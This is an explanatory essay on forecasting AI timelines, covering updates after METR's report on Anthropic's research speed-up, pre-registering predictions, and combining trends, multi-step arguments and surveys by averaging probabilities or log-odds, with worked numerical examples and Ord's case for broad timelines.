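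Patel (2026) brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together on November 27 for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, down from about 2045 nineteen months earlier. He gave a software-only singularity a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years and said the evidence didn't justify high confidence in one. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. In odds, 20% and 50% differ by a factor of four, so if Erdil started at 20%, a single observation four times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on his own would take him to even odds.

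Data may be another obstacle. Training AI for every job might take millions of recorded examples of people doing each one, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that this is true of today's algorithms, but that automated researchers would first invent algorithms that need less data. That is a good answer to someone who already expects automated research to achieve this, but it gives Erdil no reason to expect it, since he doubts the acceleration the reply depends on.

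METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and OpenAI's and Google's data on real work were less impressive than the benchmarks. A forecaster of full automation also needs to consider how much automating research would affect everything else. Suppose METR's report raises her chance of a SAR by the end of 2028 from 20% to 50%. If she gives full automation by 2035 a 70% chance after an early SAR and 20% otherwise, her overall chance rises from 30% to 45%. If she shares Erdil's doubts and gives it 40% instead of 70% after an early SAR, the same evidence about research raises her overall chance only from 24% to 30%.

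Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Like his argument about slow adoption, this bears on the date of economic transformation far more than on the date of a SAR.

### Predictions to write down first

People can usually reconcile a result with what they already believed. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down, before the result arrives, how probable each outcome would be on each view. Suppose METR repeats its assessment in October 2027, and the forecaster from the first example starts with her revised probabilities of 46%, 35% and 19%. She might prepare this table.

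| Anthropic's pace compared with its historical rate | If fast | If medium | If slow | New probabilities (fast, medium, slow) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1.5 times | 10% | 30% | 60% | 17%, 40%, 43% |
| 1.5 to 3 times | 40% | 50% | 35% | 43%, 41%, 16% |
| Above 3 times | 50% | 20% | 5% | 74%, 23%, 3% |

The middle result would hardly move her, although supporters of every view would probably claim it as confirmation.

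Sceptics and proponents have both made predictions of this kind. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said it would be "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even if the agent was too slow and expensive to sell. He also said he would change his views substantially if companies were rapidly letting AI make broad decisions, including moving large sums of money. METR's report gives a partial view of one company, and a faster pace on well-specified tasks doesn't meet that condition.

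Anthropic said in March 2025 that it expected AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* described what that prediction implied would happen before then, so that people could start judging it before its deadline.

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's predictions for 2027 are of limited use for choosing between their views. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right, that barely counts against Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence that year and would presumably expect those things too. Whether a SAR arrives that year is a better test. If the chance of that is 55% on Kokotajlo's view and 5% on Erdil's, its arrival would favour Kokotajlo by 11 to 1, while its absence would favour Erdil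 by only about 2 to 1.

### Revisions that someone could have predicted

The forecaster's own figures imply chances of about 26%, 43% and 31% for the three outcomes in the table for October 2027. If she weights the new probabilities of fast progress by those chances, the average is 46%, the same as her starting probability. This is always true of a consistent forecaster, who may expect to change her mind but can't expect to move in a particular direction on average. If she thinks next year's results will probably raise her probability of fast progress, and a smaller chance of a larger fall doesn't balance this, she should raise it now.

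Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions fail this check. He describes the people who made them as "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting faster progress for months. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Someone who ignored that figure and then revised sharply on METR's was probably updating too slowly in the autumn, though METR's independence still justified some of the change. Mowshowitz also worries that people who now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline are making the opposite error.

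A run of revisions in one direction is only weak evidence that a forecaster revises too slowly. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier in April, August and November, but three revisions all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. A forecaster who gives an event 10% and then sees it happen must have raised her estimate overall, even if 10% was reasonable. To detect slow revision, she needs records of her forecasts on many separate questions.

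She should also track the probability of a fixed event, such as a SAR by the end of 2030, rather than her median date. A median can drift predictably even if she makes no mistakes. In most months nothing dramatic happens and it moves slightly later, but occasionally a result like METR's brings it forward by a year or more.

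## Combining trends, arguments and surveys in one estimate

A forecaster who tracks the probability of a fixed event needs one estimate, but a trend, a multi-step argument and a survey will usually give her three different ones. To combine them, she converts each to a probability of the same milestone by the same date and takes a weighted average. She then changes the weights to see how much the result depends on them.

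### Converting the inputs

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, will arrive by the end of 2039. This table uses LEAP's figures for the survey and invented figures for the rest.

| Input | Starting figure | Adjustment | Chance of AGI by 2039 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend | 80% chance that time horizons pass her threshold by then | 75% chance that AI past the threshold would count as AGI | 60% |
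| Multi-step argument | 3%, with capable robots at 60% as the last step | The definition doesn't require robots, so she divides by 0.6 | 5% |
| Survey | 25%, if experts agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% chance that they agree | 20% |

The 75% is the hardest figure to estimate, because it has to cover every doubt about whether progress in software extends to other work.

### Two ways to average

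She gives the trend a weight of 0.5, the argument 0.2 and the survey 0.3. The simpler rule is a weighted average of the probabilities:

0.5 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 37%

The other common rule averages log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Her inputs have log-odds of 0.405, −2.944 and −1.386, so the weighted average is

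0.5 × 0.405 + 0.2 × (−2.944) + 0.3 × (−1.386) ≈ −0.802

Converting this back to a probability gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.802), or about 31%. The next table makes one change at a time.

| Change | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 31% |
| Double the argument's weight to 0.4 and shrink the others in proportion | 29% | 21% |
| Leave the argument out | 45% | 43% |
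| Give all three equal weight | 28% | 21% |
| Lower the argument's figure from 5% to 0.4% | 36% | 21% |
| Lower the chance that AI past the threshold is AGI from 75% to 40% | 23% | 20% |

Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds give almost the same result when the argument is left out. The results differ most when one input is close to 0% or 100%. Cutting the argument's figure to 0.4% lowers the average of probabilities by one percentage point and the log-odds result by ten. An input of exactly zero would make the log-odds result zero, whatever the other inputs were.

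Whichever rule she uses, she should apply it to the probabilities for each year, not to the median dates. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 2028 and gives 80% by 2030 and 86% by 2035, while another has a median of 2050 and gives 10% and 20% for the same years. Averaging their medians gives 2039, but averaging their probabilities gives 45% by 2030 and 53% by 2035, which puts the combined median around 2033.

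### Which rule works better

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging probabilities is correct when the inputs describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. For example, a speaker who makes a claim about "Cambridge" might be equally likely to mean either of two cities. If the claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other, the answer is 55%. Averaging log-odds is correct, for example, when two sources have separate evidence but each reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence justifies.

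Averaging is the wrong way to combine forecasts from two well-calibrated forecasters with separate evidence. If both started at 50% and each independently reached 80%, their combined evidence supports 94%. If both reached 80% by reading the same METR graph, the combined estimate should stay at 80%.

Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, also give a theoretical argument for averaging log-odds. They show that it can match what a Bayesian would conclude after hearing other people's opinions, while under standard assumptions averaging probabilities can do so only in trivial cases. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the opposite choice, using the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging log-odds gives 3.2%.

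Tests on human forecasts have mostly favoured averaging log-odds over averaging probabilities. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) found this with forecasts from over 1,300 people in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, and moving the averaged forecast further from 50% improved accuracy again. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, averaging log-odds gave a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) of 0.130, compared with 0.138 for averaging probabilities. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved both scores by about twice as much as switching from probabilities to log-odds did.

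Tests on AI forecasters have given different results. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, combined 1,121 pairs of AI models, each excluding the best model in its group, and counted how often a pair did at least as well as that model.

| Weights | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 6.2% of pairs | 4.6% of pairs |
| Learned from other questions | 28.1% of pairs | 7.5% of pairs |

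The learned weights didn't have to add up to one, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. The second row therefore reflects this correction as well as the difference between the two averages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found no consistent advantage for log-odds when combining repeated AI forecasts. It also proves that the Brier score of an average of probabilities is never worse than the average Brier score of the separate forecasts. This guarantee doesn't extend to log-odds.

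None of these tests involved questions that take decades to settle. For AI timelines, averaging probabilities seems the better default for combining rival accounts of what AGI requires. Averaging log-odds would give the most influence to the most extreme figure, which often comes from a long list of steps and may be low only because the forecaster mishandled the dependence between them. Averaging log-odds makes more sense for combining the overall judgements of several people with good track records. If the two methods give very different answers, the forecaster should re-examine the extreme input before choosing a method.

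### Choosing the weights

A good record on similar questions deserves weight, but few records cover questions that are similar enough. Peng and colleagues could learn weights because every group of models had answered more than 1,000 of the same questions, and nobody has a record like that for AGI. In their April 2026 review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues describe turning short-run records into weights for long-run forecasts as an open problem. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'. Recent records should therefore count for much more in a forecast of coding ability in 2027 than in one of AGI by 2039.

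A trend deserves less weight the further it has to continue beyond the data to cross the threshold, which may happen well before the date in the question. With seven-month doublings, METR's trend has to hold until about 2034 to reach a hundred work-years, slightly further than Kokotajlo's rule of thumb would extend it.

The weight should also reflect how closely the input measures the milestone. A coding trend should get more weight in a forecast of the Automated Coder than in a forecast of AI that can run a hospital. But the forecaster in the example has already multiplied the trend by 75% for this reason, so also lowering its weight would count the same doubt twice.

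Independence is the easiest of these considerations to overlook. With equal weights, her three inputs average 28%. If she adds two simulations that both extend METR's time horizons and each give 60%, the average rises to 41%, although she has no new data. She should combine the trend and the simulations into one input before averaging. She should also discount the surveys, because many respondents have seen the same graph and product launches.

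Sarma and colleagues treat the move towards earlier dates as a robust signal partly because it appears across independent methods, including surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. This is inconsistent with their warning elsewhere that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. The warning is a good reason to give the agreement between methods less weight than they do. Their ratings of individual signals are more useful. They rate robustness as high for growth in computing power and investment, medium for the continuation of scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more computing power and data), and low for specific dates.

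The review advises against averaging forecasts as if each were an independent data point. Instead, it sorts experts into those who think scaling up current methods is enough, those who think AGI needs new ideas, and those who expect slow economic change whatever AI can do. Planners can test a policy against each view, but the grouping doesn't produce a probability. The review finds that the field's influential models lack independent replication. It mostly assumes that investment and progress continue, and doesn't work out what a long stagnation would look like.

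### Treating steps as reasons for the trend to bend

Averaging treats a multi-step argument and the trend as competing forecasts. A forecaster who can see the argument's individual steps can instead treat each one as something that might slow the trend, then estimate how likely it is to do so and how long the delay would be.

Suppose the trend alone gives her a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, 40% by 2034 and 60% by 2039. These figures allow for different doubling times and thresholds but not for a shortage of computing power. She sees a 40% chance of a shortage that would delay AGI by five years. If it happens, AGI arrives by 2039 only if it would otherwise have arrived by 2034. Her new estimate is

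0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%

| Delay if computing power runs short | Chance of AGI by 2039 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60% |
| 5 years | 52% |
| 10 years | 40% |
| AGI never arrives | 36% |

Multiplying the trend's 60% by a 60% chance of enough computing power would have given 36%, which assumes that a shortage prevents AGI forever. Most of the obstacles in the debate would only delay AGI, so the length of the delay deserves as much attention as its probability. Research sometimes provides an estimate of that length. For example, Whitfill and colleagues calculated a delay of four to seven years from slower growth in computing budgets.

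The timing of the obstacle also matters, because a shortage that begins in 2032 can't delay AGI that arrives earlier. If the trend alone gives a 25% chance of AGI before 2032, the estimate in the ten-year row rises from 40% to 46%.

Sarma and colleagues list other possible causes of a slowdown, including tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. They also cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. The forecaster shouldn't simply add the delays together, because tight credit would reduce spending on chips, so those two delays would overlap. She should also include events that could bring the date forward, such as AI taking over more of AI research.

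This method needs reasons that she can examine, and a survey usually provides only numbers. She can therefore use the argument to adjust the trend and then average the result with the survey. With a weight of 0.7 on the adjusted trend and 0.3 on the survey, she gets

0.7 × 52% + 0.3 × 20% ≈ 42%

This is five percentage points above the 37% she got by averaging all three inputs. The difference comes from treating computing power as a cause of delay instead of including the argument's 5% probability of AGI as a separate input in the average.

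### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that nearly everyone should forecast a wide range of dates. Well-informed people disagree so much that a forecaster who gives a narrow range implies that the others have little chance of seeing things more clearly. Many of those people also give wide ranges. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years.

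Disagreement is a good reason to avoid a narrow range, but it doesn't determine how wide the range should be. Averaging probabilities tends to make the combined forecast too cautious even when each forecaster is well calibrated, because it doesn't add up their separate evidence. Ord also wrote before METR's November report on Anthropic, which is much more informative about a Superhuman AI Researcher than about the transformation of society. A forecaster could reasonably narrow her range for the Superhuman AI Researcher and keep a very wide one for the transformation of society.

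### Planning for early and late dates

Ord illustrates the consequences by dividing the Kokotajlo forecast he was using into American presidential terms. The forecast gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A planner who assumed it would happen in the next term, the most likely one, would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

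Ord advises people who work on AI risk to keep some projects that take years to produce results. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. For someone who puts that chance at 50%, it keeps half. Plans for later dates also shouldn't depend too much on today's leaders and companies. By 2035, China might have a much stronger chip industry, and public opinion might support very different laws.

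People who accept a broad distribution can still argue that early dates should count for more in planning. Few people are working on the problem now, current conditions are easier to plan for, and an early arrival would leave less time to make AI safe. Suppose a year of safety work does four times as much good if transformative AI arrives within five years as it does if AI arrives later. If early arrival has a 20% chance, it contributes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units of expected benefit, and later arrival contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The early dates then matter as much to the plan as all the later ones combined, although their probability is still 20%. A forecaster who also raised that probability because early arrival is important would count its importance twice.

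Ord agrees that the world as a whole should do more to prepare for early AI, but he suspects that specialists may already be focusing on it too heavily. Sarma and colleagues add that the harms of excessive precaution, such as research that never happens, are hard to see. They suggest planning for different dates depending on the decision. Security measures should be based on the shorter plausible timelines, because dangerous abilities matter as soon as a model has them. Job programmes can respond to measured changes in employment, if governments have already built the systems to deliver the programmes.
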